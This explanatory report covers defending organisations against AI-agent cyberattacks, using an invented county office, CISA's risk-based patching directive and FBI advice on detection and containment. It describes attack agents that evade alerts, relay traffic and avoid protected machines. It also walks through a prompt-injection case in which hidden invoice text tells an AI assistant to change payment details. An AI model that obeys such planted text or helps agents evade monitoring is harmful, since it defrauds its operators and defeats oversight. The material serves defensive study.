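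Few organisations can install everything at once. To help them choose, CISA's alert refers them to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is compulsory for federal civilian agencies but excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. Contractors have to follow it only if their contracts require it, although agencies must check whether those contracts need changing. Everyone else can treat it as advice. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA's Chris Butera told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications.

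The directive sets a deadline for each flaw on each system by asking four yes-or-no questions:

- **Exposure:** can strangers reach the system from a public network?
- **Known exploitation:** is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- **Automation:** can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding the system to exploiting the flaw?
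- **Impact:** does the flaw give an attacker total control, or only partial control?

Agencies have to work out exposure themselves, but CISA publishes the other three answers for every flaw listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the deadline for each of the sixteen combinations of answers.

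| Flaw and system | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
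| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

These are calendar days, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, so the fix for a flaw added to the catalogue on a Friday can be due on Monday.

The forensic check looks for signs that an attacker has already used the flaw. It is necessary because an update rarely removes an intruder who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's recommended timetable. Within two hours of a flaw's listing, an agency decides whether it needs the check. Within a day, it saves the evidence and then installs the update, because anything in a computer's memory disappears when the machine is switched off. It completes a written report within three days.

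Summaries of the directive can be slightly wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a vendor of vulnerability-management software, says every catalogued flaw that gives an attacker total control needs a fix and a forensic check within three days. But CERT/CC's table allows 14 days for some of these flaws, if the system isn't exposed and attackers can't automate the attack.

### Why a severity score isn't enough

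For years, organisations decided what to fix first mainly by a flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Federal agencies no longer have to prioritise by this score, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026). The score reflects how much harm a flaw could do in general, but not whether anyone is using it or whether strangers can reach Dana's machine.

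Suppose the same flaw, with the same severity score, affects Alder's permit portal and its internal file server. The flaw gives attackers total control, they can automate its use, and it isn't in CISA's catalogue yet. Under the directive, a federal agency in Dana's position would have three days to fix the portal and 60 days to fix the file server. If it took the portal off the internet, the portal's deadline would also become 60 days. If CISA then added the flaw to its catalogue, both machines would need an update and a forensic check within three days.

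The directive also replaces a 2021 order that treated all recent flaws in the catalogue alike and gave agencies two weeks to fix them. Agencies can now fix the most dangerous flaws sooner, partly because they may leave many others until later. When CISA tried the method at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws it found there needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade, according to Tenable. The plan looks manageable on these figures, but they come from a single agency.

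The method depends on good information, and the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, warns that the published answers may be incomplete or hard to verify. The firm also notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws with no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. In the MONAI Label case, CISA listed the flaw more than ten weeks after Amazon discovered the attacker's server.

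Enforcement is also uncertain. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out that the 2021 order set no penalty for agencies that missed its deadlines. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs asked Mascellino who would make sure that agencies assess their risks properly instead of treating the assessment as a formality, given the deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget.

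The new deadlines apply in every case only from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet to judge them by. But agencies have had some practice with short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that agencies had two days left to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were exploiting.

### What rapid patching costs

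Wiley Rein calls the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. Recent practice supports the first point. According to Verizon's annual breach report, as cited by Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so was 43 days.

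The average also hides large differences between machines. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* reports that fixing half of the flaws takes an average of 36 days on Windows systems and 369 days on network appliances. Appliances such as firewalls often sit between an organisation and the internet, so some of the slowest machines to get updates are also among the easiest for an attacker to reach. One likely reason for the delay is that updating a firewall can temporarily cut off everyone behind it.

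New flaws also become public faster than organisations can patch them all, which was one of CISA's reasons for the directive, according to Mascellino. That is a good reason not to rush every update, but defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will use. The directive's four questions are an attempt to guess which ones, and a wrong guess could leave a dangerous flaw open until the next upgrade.

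A hurried update can also break the system it is meant to protect. This risk got a lot of attention in November, when a series of outages interrupted Microsoft's email and office services, delayed banking at JPMorgan Chase, affected Apple and the National Security Agency, and grounded flights for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, wrote that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, but Skinner notes that the Agriculture Department reported a cyber incident.

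The outages are weaker evidence against rapid patching than they may seem. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their article that Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade, which isn't necessarily a security fix. The link is clearest for the National Security Agency's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This case is enough to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often urgent patches cause outages.

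Delaying a patch also carries risks. Nextgov/FCW reported in October that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach. Staff can often reverse a bad update, which usually does its damage straight away, but they cannot undo the theft of a database.

It probably makes sense for most organisations to install a few updates very quickly and test the rest first. Even an urgent update can go on one machine before the others. If Dana doesn't trust an update to the permit portal, she can take the portal offline for the evening while she tests it. Residents won't be able to use it for a few hours, but attackers won't be able to reach it either.

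### Logins that a fake page can't steal

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The proof is often a code from a phone, and an attacker can steal that code with a fake login page. The victim types the password and the code into the fake page, and the attacker's software enters both on the real site before the code expires.

CISA recommends phishing-resistant sign-in methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys. The user's device signs a request from the website with a secret that it never shares, and the signature is valid only for the web address the browser is visiting. A fake page therefore can't collect anything that works on the real one.

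This mainly keeps attackers out, but it also makes it harder for them to move between systems once they're inside. In the Alder example, the attacker finds Dana's office password in an old backup and uses it on the file server. If the server also required her security key, the password alone wouldn't be enough.

Automation makes a password-only login riskier because attackers can make many guesses with little effort. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts in four days, and one correct guess could have been enough to get into an account without a second login step. In its December announcement, the FBI described scripts on attackers' servers that tried passwords through proxies, which hide where the attempts come from, and tested several ways of logging in to Microsoft's email servers.

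That last detail helps explain why CISA also wants organisations to eliminate "legacy authentication". Some older email programs and protocols accept a password alone, even when the normal login page requires more. An agent that fails at the login page can try these older routes, and it needs only one that was left on by mistake.

Stronger logins don't help against a software flaw that lets an attacker skip the login. An attacker may also get around them by stealing the cookie that keeps a browser logged in, or by persuading a help desk to register a new device. Programs that run unattended, such as overnight jobs, can't use a security key that a person has to press.

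### Fewer permissions and shorter-lived keys

Under the principle of least privilege, every account and program can do only what its job requires. Alder's nightly copying program only needs to add files to one folder, but its key controls the whole tenant. If the key were limited to that task, an attacker who stole it could fill the folder with junk but couldn't create an administrator account. Least privilege blocks the privilege stage even after an attacker has got in.

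CISA specifically advises limiting public-facing appliances and service principals to the internal resources they need. A public-facing appliance might be a device that lets staff connect from home, and a service principal is the identity an application uses in a cloud service. Excess permissions are easy to overlook while everything works, but AI agents can test a stolen key in less than a second and find out exactly what it allows.

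The FBI says attackers are avoiding traditional malware and taking over machine credentials instead, because using those credentials looks like normal business. Storm-0940 did this on a large scale when it took over ConnectWise's application identities, as The Hacker News describes. The FBI advises replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that allow only a specific task.

At Alder, the copying program would no longer keep a key in a file. Each night it would prove its identity to the cloud service and receive a token that, for example, expired after fifteen minutes and could only add files to the one folder. An attacker who found last month's token in a backup could not use it.

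The token's short lifetime is less useful if the attacker controls the portal server, because they may be able to request a new token just as the program does. Fifteen minutes is also plenty of time for an AI agent to use a token. The token's narrow permissions therefore matter more than its expiry time against an intruder on the server.

Replacing old keys can be slow because some older programs can't request tokens, and an administrator may not know what depends on a key until she turns it off and something stops working. Least privilege also helps little when a program needs broad access, as ConnectWise's backup app did, so its customers could only decide whether the convenience was worth the risk.

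### Hidden instructions for internal AI tools

Organisations increasingly have AI tools of their own. The FBI also wants limits on what these tools can do, because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can confuse the two. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction, usually called a prompt injection, in an email, an invoice or a customer's message.

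Suppose a permit office has an AI assistant that reads contractors' invoices and prepares payments. An attacker sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to replace the contractor's bank details. An employee who opens the file can't see the line, but the assistant can read it. The attacker doesn't need a password or a software flaw, because the assistant already has permission to change the details.

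The FBI says any internal system that reads untrusted material must be "architecturally barred" from making payments, modifying records or changing system settings without a person's approval. The restriction has to be architectural because a rule in the assistant's instructions is only more text, which a cleverly worded invoice might override. If the payment system itself blocks each payment until a person confirms it, the model can't bypass that check. The summary in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) mentions human approval only for payments, but the FBI's rule also covers changes to records and system settings.

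The rule still leaves a gap because the FBI's list doesn't include sending information outside the organisation. A hidden instruction could cause the assistant to include residents' addresses in its reply to the contractor, without making a payment or changing a record. Organisations would be safer if they required approval for outgoing messages that contain sensitive data, or kept such data away from any tool that reads outside mail.

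Approval also works only if people pay attention. Someone who confirms eighty routine payments a day may stop reading them. Asking less often and clearly showing what has changed would probably be safer than asking about everything.

### Boundaries inside the network

Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them, using separate equipment or rules in firewalls and other software. Alder could put its portal server in a separate part that accepts connections from the internet but can't start a connection to the file server, the directory server or the staff's laptops. An attacker who took over the portal would then have no obvious way to reach those machines.

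Dividing a network into segments blocks movement between them, and some of the second round of reconnaissance that comes before it. A flat network, where every machine can contact every other, suits AI agents especially well because they can keep trying one machine after another, a repetitive task that a human attacker might abandon. Boundaries reduce the number of machines the agents can try and give defenders more time to respond.

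Segmentation fails when the rules have too many exceptions. A printer needs to reach one server, a supplier asks for temporary access, and after a few years almost everything is connected again. Dana's laptop is also a problem, since she needs it to manage every part of the network. The FBI's advice on dedicated connections for administrators would help, for instance if she used a separate computer for that work and never read email on it.

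Network boundaries in the office also don't protect the cloud. An attacker with the nightly program's key can log in to Alder's tenant from anywhere without going through the internal network.

### Finding and cutting the attack path

The FBI advises organisations to start with the weaknesses that could lead an attacker to their most important systems and data, instead of following a list sorted by severity. CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* describes this as judging weaknesses by the access they could give an attacker.

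This advice covers weaknesses that Directive 26-04 leaves out, because the directive ranks only flaws in the public register. The register doesn't list forgotten websites, weak passwords or keys with too many permissions. A federal agency with Alder's three weaknesses could meet every deadline in the directive and still lose its residents' records.

An ordinary severity list could mislead Dana in the same way. It might begin with a critical flaw in the lobby's waiting-time screen, though that screen connects to nothing important, and leave out the key altogether. If she instead works backwards from the residents' records and the cloud tenant, she can see where each measure would interrupt the attack.

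| Change at Alder County | What the attacker loses | What the attacker might try next |
|---|---|---|
| Take the test copy offline | The easy way onto the portal server | A flaw in the real portal |
| Install portal updates quickly | Entry through known flaws | A weak password or an unknown flaw |
| Require a security key for Dana's accounts | The use of her password from the old backup | Stealing a session from her laptop |
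| Let the nightly key write to one folder only | Control of the tenant | Looking for other credentials on the server |
| Isolate the portal server | The route to the file and directory servers | Cloud services open to the internet |

CISA wants several layers of defense because each change still leaves the attacker with something else to try. If Dana has only one free afternoon, she should take down the test copy first, because that is quick, and then fix the key. The key matters more in the long run because, with narrower permissions, it would no longer give an attacker control of the tenant, however they got onto the server.

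Working backwards is harder in an organisation with thousands of accounts, where nobody knows all the paths. The FBI therefore recommends testing the network automatically to find routes to greater control before attackers do. It objects that traditional penetration tests happen only periodically and measure only how well defences hold up against attacks at human speed. If the annual test is in March and a contractor gives a key too many permissions in April, the mistake could stay in place for eleven months.

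Automated tests can overload or disrupt the systems they examine, and agents that exaggerate their successes can waste defenders' time as easily as attackers'. The testing software may also be unsafe. The Hacker News has covered a packaged copy of ARTEX that contained a backdoor. Dana would need to know where her testing tool came from and limit which systems it can access.

She would also need time to act on the results. A tool that tests Alder's network every night may find more problems in a week than one administrator can fix in a month, and she would still have to decide which ones could let an attacker reach the residents' records.

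## Detecting an automated intrusion

If any of Alder County's weaknesses stays open, Dana's next chance to protect the residents' records is to notice the attacker in time, which can mean within minutes. Microsoft investigated an attack on an internet provider in which the attacker used Cyber Strike AI. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that within seven minutes of the first command that investigators recovered, the agents went from looking around a Linux server to searching the provider's subscriber records. By the 13th minute, they had planted small remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers.

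The intrusion was contained within a few hours of the first recorded activity. The attacker may have started preparing earlier, because Microsoft could time only the activity it could see.

### How agents behave

The FBI wrote in December that agents typically make decisions faster than people, quickly modify requests that fail, and use new credentials as they discover them. Defenders can see this mainly in the timing of events, because a person could also carry out each step.

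At the internet provider, an agent probed a database service and failed. It then shifted part of its message by two bytes, allowed eight seconds for a reply instead of six, and tried again. A patient human attacker might do the same, but probably not over and over without a break. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes intrusions with more than 270 commands in an hour, nearly seven times CrowdStrike's upper figure for attackers working by hand. Administrators' scripts can run commands just as fast, so speed alone doesn't prove that an agent was responsible.

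A stolen machine credential can be easier to spot than a stolen employee password because programs behave more predictably than people. If the key for Alder's nightly copying program is used to log in from an unfamiliar address twenty seconds after somebody opened the file containing it, there is hardly any innocent explanation.

*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) recommends high-priority alerts for new credentials and access rights. At a permit office, these events might happen a few times a month, so one person could check them all. A large company would have to filter them first.

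### Logs that an intruder can't delete

CISA advises organisations to collect their logs on a separate platform that staff monitor and protect from tampering. An intruder who controls Alder's portal server can erase the logs on that server, but not copies already sent to the platform. A central platform also lets Dana compare records from different systems and connect events that don't look especially alarming separately. For example, the portal's log might show that somebody opened the key file, and the cloud tenant's log might show that somebody used the key.

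Servers have to send copies of their logs to the logging platform quickly. If Alder's servers sent them once a night, an intruder who got in after lunch would have all afternoon to delete the evidence. The platform also needs its own administrator account. If Dana kept the platform in the same tenant as the county's email, the stolen key would give access to both.

Even complete logs won't help stop an intrusion if nobody reads the alerts. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a few IT staff and nobody monitoring alerts overnight. Without that monitoring, the logs will mostly help staff work out what happened after an attack. Eichenbaum wants the federal government to help pay for monitoring that such organisations could share.

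### Bursts of activity and disabled tools

CISA also wants organisations to watch for "high-volume bursts of activity", which would catch an attack like Storm-0940's password spraying. But bursts are common on public websites. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article from the penetration-testing company TrustedSec, says security teams used to talk more about blocking sources that repeatedly scanned their applications. Many came to accept the scans as background noise because their addresses kept changing and blocking them was a nuisance.

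A burst inside the network is rarer and gives Dana more information. Her portal server doesn't need to contact every laptop in the office, so an alert for that would probably produce few false alarms.

Some attacks produce no obvious burst of requests. Vapor Panda's agents sent requests slowly enough to stay below many alert thresholds. In the South Korean thefts, Vehent writes, the requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries. They were correctly formed and went to services meant to answer such queries, including one for checking the progress of a loan application.

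No single request looked odd, so defenders had to combine several weak signs. For example, a session might open unusually many different records, with record numbers that followed a regular pattern. The same kind of query might also arrive from many addresses at once.

Most Alder residents look up one or two permits, so a visitor who opens 400 in numerical order is suspicious. An alert that counts records per session would catch this visitor, but one that counts requests per minute might miss them if they worked slowly. If the attacker started a new session for each record, Dana would need to look for the pattern across sessions.

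The other sign in CISA's advice is a disabled security tool. A tool that stops reporting at two in the morning may only be updating itself, but it is worth waking someone to check. This alert won't catch attackers who leave the tools running and work on machines that don't have them. The FBI saw attackers list the Windows machines that lacked a particular security product, and Trent (2026) writes in *ARTEX at Scale* that Vapor Panda's agents deliberately avoided protected machines. Dana therefore also needs a list of machines that never had the software.

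### Unusual outgoing traffic

Most servers contact only a few outside systems. Alder's portal server might connect to the county's cloud tenant, an email service and an update site. CISA recommends looking for departures from this routine, because attack frameworks may connect to external services while they exploit a flaw or steal data.

An attacker can test for some flaws by trying to make the target connect to a machine the attacker controls. If it connects, the flaw is exploitable. Defenders can spot such a test in a log of outgoing connections, even when the website shows no error. The log can also reveal theft, for example if the portal server sends forty gigabytes to an address it has never contacted before.

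The attack on the internet provider shows a way around this check. When direct connections to the outside failed, the agents turned a neighbouring server into a relay and used it to keep control of the first one, according to Decipher. A defender who watched only the first server's outside connections could have missed the new route. But the failed attempts were a warning sign, so it makes sense to record blocked connections as well as successful ones.

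Data can also leave by a normal route. In South Korea, the services returned the stolen information in response to queries. At Alder, an attacker with the cloud key could download files directly from the tenant without using the office network, so Dana would need the cloud service's records to see the download.

Traffic to a language model is a poor clue, because the framework usually runs on the attacker's server. However, Vehent cites a Google finding that a China-linked group ran models inside cloud environments it had broken into. Victims of that method might notice unexplained computing costs before any suspicious connection.

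### How reliable the FBI's indicators are

The FBI announcement lists signs that can help distinguish ARTEX from other frameworks. The word "artex" may appear in file names or in a user agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website, as in "artex-auth-pentest". File names may contain consecutive numbers. Attackers may also create account names within seconds.

Finding the word "artex" is useful, but its absence does little to rule out an attack. Attackers may change the label after their first look around, so Dana should search the earliest suspicious requests most carefully. The FBI also warns of labels that include the victim's own domain name or reassuring words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". Other labels look ordinary. Vehent notes that the user agents Microsoft observed belonged to common programming tools, and many harmless programs use the same ones.

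Rapid account creation can be innocent too. A school might create accounts for 300 new pupils in a few seconds every September. Two new administrator accounts created in the middle of the night at a permit office with forty employees would be much harder to explain.

The announcement's list of attackers' IP addresses has 102 entries, by Constantin's count. The FBI calls the list "historically observed infrastructure" and advises organisations to check it against current network data or other intelligence, and to investigate an address before blocking it. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that belonged to an attacker in October may belong to a harmless business in December.

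The list is therefore better for searching old logs than for blocking new visitors. If someone tried Alder's login page from one of the addresses on 20 October, Dana has good reason to check what else happened that day. A visit from the same address on 20 December is much weaker evidence, and an automatic block might only lock out a builder who wants a permit. Even the October match wouldn't prove a break-in, because much of the activity the FBI linked to the addresses was scanning and password testing.

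| Indicator | How an attacker can change it | Best use | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Rent another server or use a proxy | Searching logs from the period of the attacks | The address has a new user |
| "artex" in a user agent or file name | Change a setting or edit the code | Finding careless operators, especially in their first scans | A researcher or authorised tester |
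| Behaviour, such as rapid changes to failed requests | Slow the agents down or limit what they try | Continuous monitoring | Backups, bulk imports and other automation |

An address may be useful for only a few days, since half of the exposed ARTEX consoles disappeared within eight days. The tool's name can last longer, but only until an operator changes it or switches to a renamed fork. Huntress also mentions markers that the tool leaks, including "intent IDs". These probably last longer still because an operator may not know about them, although a developer could remove them from the next version.

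Behaviour should remain useful for detection the longest, because attackers have to give something up to hide it. TrustedSec points out that operators can sacrifice some speed and breadth to be quieter, but agents running in parallel still generate traffic. An attacker who slows the agents to a human pace loses much of the reason for using them against a single victim, but could still attack many organisations at once, as Vapor Panda did.

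### Telling a test from an attack

Authorised testers run the same frameworks as attackers and leave the same traces. Suppose Alder hires a company to test the permit portal, and on Wednesday the logs fill with scans, altered requests and the word "artex". If Dana mistakes the test for an attack, she may take the portal offline for no reason. If a real attacker arrives that day and she thinks it is part of the test, the mistake could do much more damage. The fake labels the FBI describes seem intended to cause this second mistake.

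A user agent can't prove that a test is authorized, since anyone can write "authorized" in it. Dana needs details that she and the testers agreed beforehand, such as the addresses they'll use, the hours, the systems they may touch and a phone number. She should still investigate similar activity from any other address. Some organisations keep a test secret to see whether their staff notice it. In that case, at least one person who can be reached at any hour has to know about the test.

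Public websites have a related problem with bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers to find flaws. TrustedSec thinks these programmes helped make constant, noisy testing seem normal. It suggests clear rules on which systems researchers may test with automated tools, how many requests they may send and who can approve exceptions. The rules wouldn't stop a criminal, but they would give Dana a reason to block a source that ignored them.

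False alarms may become more common if organisations follow the FBI's advice to test their own networks automatically. A tool that looks for attack paths every night will set off some of the same alerts as ARTEX. If those alerts are turned off during the test, a real attacker won't trigger them either. It would be safer to exclude only the testing machine and to watch it closely, because anyone who took it over could attack without setting off those alerts.

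### Noisy, but often too fast

The FBI flash states, under the heading "Compressed Detection Window", that ARTEX produces a lot of "forensically noisy" traffic, which may trigger alerts, but that the attack can be over before defenders have coordinated a response.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* repeats several examples from Google Threat Intelligence Group. In one intrusion, an agent generated 240 log events while trying to use its access to a database to take control of the server. In another, an agent conspicuously used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 people inside the organisation. But Google also reported that one attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in one case in 15 minutes.

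Tracebit points out that a noisy intrusion can still go undetected. The 240 events are mixed in with everything else that happened in the same hour, and someone has to work out which ones matter while the agents continue the attack.

Scans from the internet arrive before the break-in, when there is still time to act, but public websites receive so many that few people would respond to one. The more unusual activity starts once the agents are inside, and at the internet provider they were searching subscriber records within seven minutes. An analyst who took ten minutes to open the alert would have been too late to prevent that search, but might still have protected the other servers.

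According to Zorz, Florian Roth wrote on his blog that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a working system offline takes an hour. Containment covers what to do in that hour, but detection can help by producing an alert that needs little interpretation.

A decoy, or canary, is one way to get such an alert. It might be a fake password or storage folder that no employee has any reason to use. CISA's alert doesn't mention decoys, but they suit this problem well because agents that try everything are likely to try the decoy too.

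Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested the idea in a replica of an Amazon cloud environment. It gave agents in an ARTEX fork an account with limited permissions and ran the attack 59 times with six language models. The agents touched a decoy in every run. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes with five of the models and about twelve and a half minutes with the sixth.

The environment also contained nine traps meant to confuse the agents, including a fake security report that described genuinely vulnerable systems as decoys. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys or traps, and in 11 of 59 runs with them. The model GLM-5.3 did best against the traps, succeeding in five of nine runs with a median time of about 48 minutes. Its median time to the first decoy was under three minutes, so a defender would have had roughly 45 minutes to react.

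Real organisations may have less time than that, because the traps probably slowed the agents as well as misleading them, and Tracebit designed both the network and the defences. Attackers who read the results can also tell their agents to be more careful. Vehent argues that only a combination of weak signs will reveal an attacker who uses an organisation's own services as intended. A decoy partly solves this problem, because normal use shouldn't trigger it. At the South Korean firms, however, a decoy would have helped only if the attackers had happened to request a fake customer record.

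### Cases in which defences blocked the agents

The clearest government example is in the FBI flash. The attackers tried to reach the servers that control accounts by four methods, including reusing stolen login tickets and scrambled passwords, but endpoint protection stopped them. This software runs on laptops and servers, where it watches what programs do and blocks suspicious behaviour.

This block was valuable because control of those servers would have given the attackers access to most of the network, but it doesn't show that the whole intrusion failed. Trent writes that Vapor Panda's agents switched paths when something blocked them, and the flash doesn't include the number of victims the software protected this way.

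Attackers' habit of avoiding protected machines is further evidence that the security software is a real obstacle. Trent's account comes from CrowdStrike, which sells such software and benefits from the claim, but the FBI's statement about the blocked attempts supports it. For Dana, one unprotected server could undo the benefit, particularly if it is the old server that holds both the permit portal and the forgotten test copy.

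The internet provider's defenders contained the attack on the same day, but only after the agents had searched the subscriber records and reached several other servers.

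## Containing an intrusion in time

Some delay in containing an intrusion is unavoidable because staff have to work out what is happening. But they also lose time on questions they could have settled months earlier, such as who may disconnect a server at night. CISA's advice on responding to an attack is mostly about settling these questions beforehand. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, identifies "advance authorization" as one of the alert's main requests.

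### Playbooks for four kinds of incident

CISA wants organisations to write and regularly rehearse playbooks, or step-by-step plans, for four kinds of incident: attacks on public-facing systems, identity compromise (an intruder taking over someone's account), abuse of API permissions, and exposed secrets such as passwords and keys. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data or actions from another. An intruder can abuse it by making requests that it allows, or that it should refuse but doesn't.

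CISA doesn't specify what each playbook has to decide. At Alder County, Dana would need answers to at least these questions:

| Incident | Example at Alder County | What to decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a public-facing system | An intruder gets onto the permit portal's server | Who may take the portal offline, and for how long? How can residents apply in the meantime? |
| Identity compromise | An intruder logs in as Dana | Who can disable her account? Which spare administrator account can the office use? |
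| Abuse of API permissions | A supplier's backup app starts reading files it has never needed | Who can withdraw the app's permission? How long can the county go without new backups? |
| Exposed secrets | An intruder finds the nightly program's key | Which programs use the key? Can Dana suspend it before she has a replacement? |

Identity compromise is difficult for Alder to handle because Dana is the only administrator. If an intruder changes her password, she needs another way in, perhaps a spare account whose security key is in the office safe. If someone calls and asks her colleagues to open the safe, they need a way to check that the caller is Dana.

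Deleting the file that contained an exposed key doesn't help, since the intruder may have a copy of the key. The playbook should include steps for Dana to suspend the key and then look for anything the intruder did with it, such as creating an account.

Rehearsals can reveal mistakes in the plan. Suppose Dana suspends the key on a quiet afternoon and residents can no longer pay their permit fees, because the contractor used the same key for payments. The staff probably wouldn't have found this by talking through the plan, because nobody in the office knew the key was shared.

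### People who can act without asking

Under "Identify system owners", CISA also wants organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The owner is usually the person responsible for the service, who knows how an interruption would affect people. Alder's permit manager might agree in March that Dana can close the portal for up to twelve hours without calling him for approval.

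One authorised person isn't enough, because Dana will sometimes be asleep or on holiday. A colleague with little technical knowledge could suspend the key if they had one page of instructions, had practised, and had an account that let them do it from home. Eichenbaum told Zurier that organisations should decide who has the authority and "then give them the means to act when it counts".

### The case for automatic containment

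The FBI went further in its December announcement, writing that core containment actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, "should be configured to execute automatically". Security staff can then review what happened and do more if necessary. CISA describes an authorised person taking the action but doesn't rule out automation.

The main argument for the FBI's approach is that an agent can test a stolen credential faster than any on-call administrator can respond. Automation also works when nobody is on call. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security told Zurier that attackers have the advantage if they operate at machine speed while defenders govern access "at human speed". He wants the government to fund defensive automation and set practical standards for automated containment.

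Most organisations already use a simple form of automatic containment, the account lockout. Most of Storm-0940's password spraying ended in lockouts, and nobody had to approve each one. But a lockout can also keep out the account's real owner, and an outsider can cause disruption with any automatic rule they can trigger. For example, an attacker could lock out the payroll clerk the day before payday by deliberately entering the wrong password.

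### The harm of a wrong cut-off

A rule that isolates a whole system can do much more harm. If software mistakes a hospital's backup for data theft and disconnects the medication records, nurses may have to treat patients without being able to check their allergies. If it isolates a payment system, wages may arrive late.

Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos described a similar problem to Zurier. Somebody at a small water utility gets a warning at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water. An automatic rule has to make the same decision correctly, and the person who writes it may not know how the plant works. Small organisations could gain the most from automation because they have nobody watching at night, but for the same reason a mistake might go uncorrected until morning.

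Even a justified shutdown is disruptive. FinCEN took systems offline after its breach in November and gave banks extra time to file reports. Otto lists the FinCEN breach among those linked to ARTEX, but doesn't identify who made the link. A badly written automatic rule could cause the public the same disruption over a false alarm.

The FBI's Countershift campaign offers a compromise. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brett Leatherman, head of the bureau's cyber division, advised organisations to decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. This is better than automating all isolation, because "affected systems" can include both a receptionist's laptop and a hospital's records server, and isolating the server could disrupt care.

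The easiest actions to automate are those that staff can quickly reverse and that do little harm in the meantime:

| Action | How to reverse it | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable for automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a login session | The user logs in again | A minute or two | Yes |
| Suspend a key that one program uses | Switch the key back on | A routine job runs late | Yes, after a test |
| Isolate one employee's laptop | Reconnect it | One person can't work | Usually |
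| Isolate the server behind a public website | Reconnect it | Nobody can use the site | If the owner has agreed |
| Isolate hospital records or a payment system | Reconnect it and catch up by hand | Possibly lasting harm | A person should usually decide |
| Delete an account or wipe a machine | Restore a backup, if one exists | Lost data and evidence | No |

An action that is easy to reverse can still cause permanent harm. Staff might reconnect the hospital's server in a minute, but they can't undo a wrong dose given while it was offline. Whether software should act without approval can also depend on the time of day. Alder could let software close the permit portal at 2 a.m. but require Dana's approval during office hours.

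Suspending a key before deleting it also helps, because Dana can switch it back on if the alarm was false. She would have to replace a deleted key in every program that used it.

### An illustrative timeline

The following attack on Alder County is invented, and all the times are assumptions. The intruder gains privileged access in two hours and 20 minutes, which fits the FBI's statement that some intrusions took less than three hours.

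- 00:30: Agents start scanning the county's systems.
- 01:30: They log in to the forgotten test copy of the permit portal.
- 02:00: They plant a remote-control program on the server, and security software raises an alert.
- 02:50: They find the nightly program's key and use it to enter the cloud tenant with privileged access.
- 02:52: They create a second administrator account.
- 03:00: Using that account, they start copying the residents' records from the county's backups.
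- 03:40: They finish copying.

The defenders aim to suspend the key before 02:50. The first team has to find someone to approve this, the second already has approval, and the third has a rule that suspends any key stored on a server where such an alert occurs. The first two teams, which rely on people, have somebody on call.

| Step | Team that needs an approver | Team with preapproved actions | Team with automatic revocation |
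|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the person on call | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | None |
| Log in and read the alert | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
| Reach an approver | 60 minutes | None | None |
| Explain the problem and get a decision | 15 minutes | None | None |
| Suspend the key | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| **Total** | **95 minutes** | **20 minutes** | **1 minute** |
| **Time of suspension** | **03:35** | **02:20** | **02:01** |

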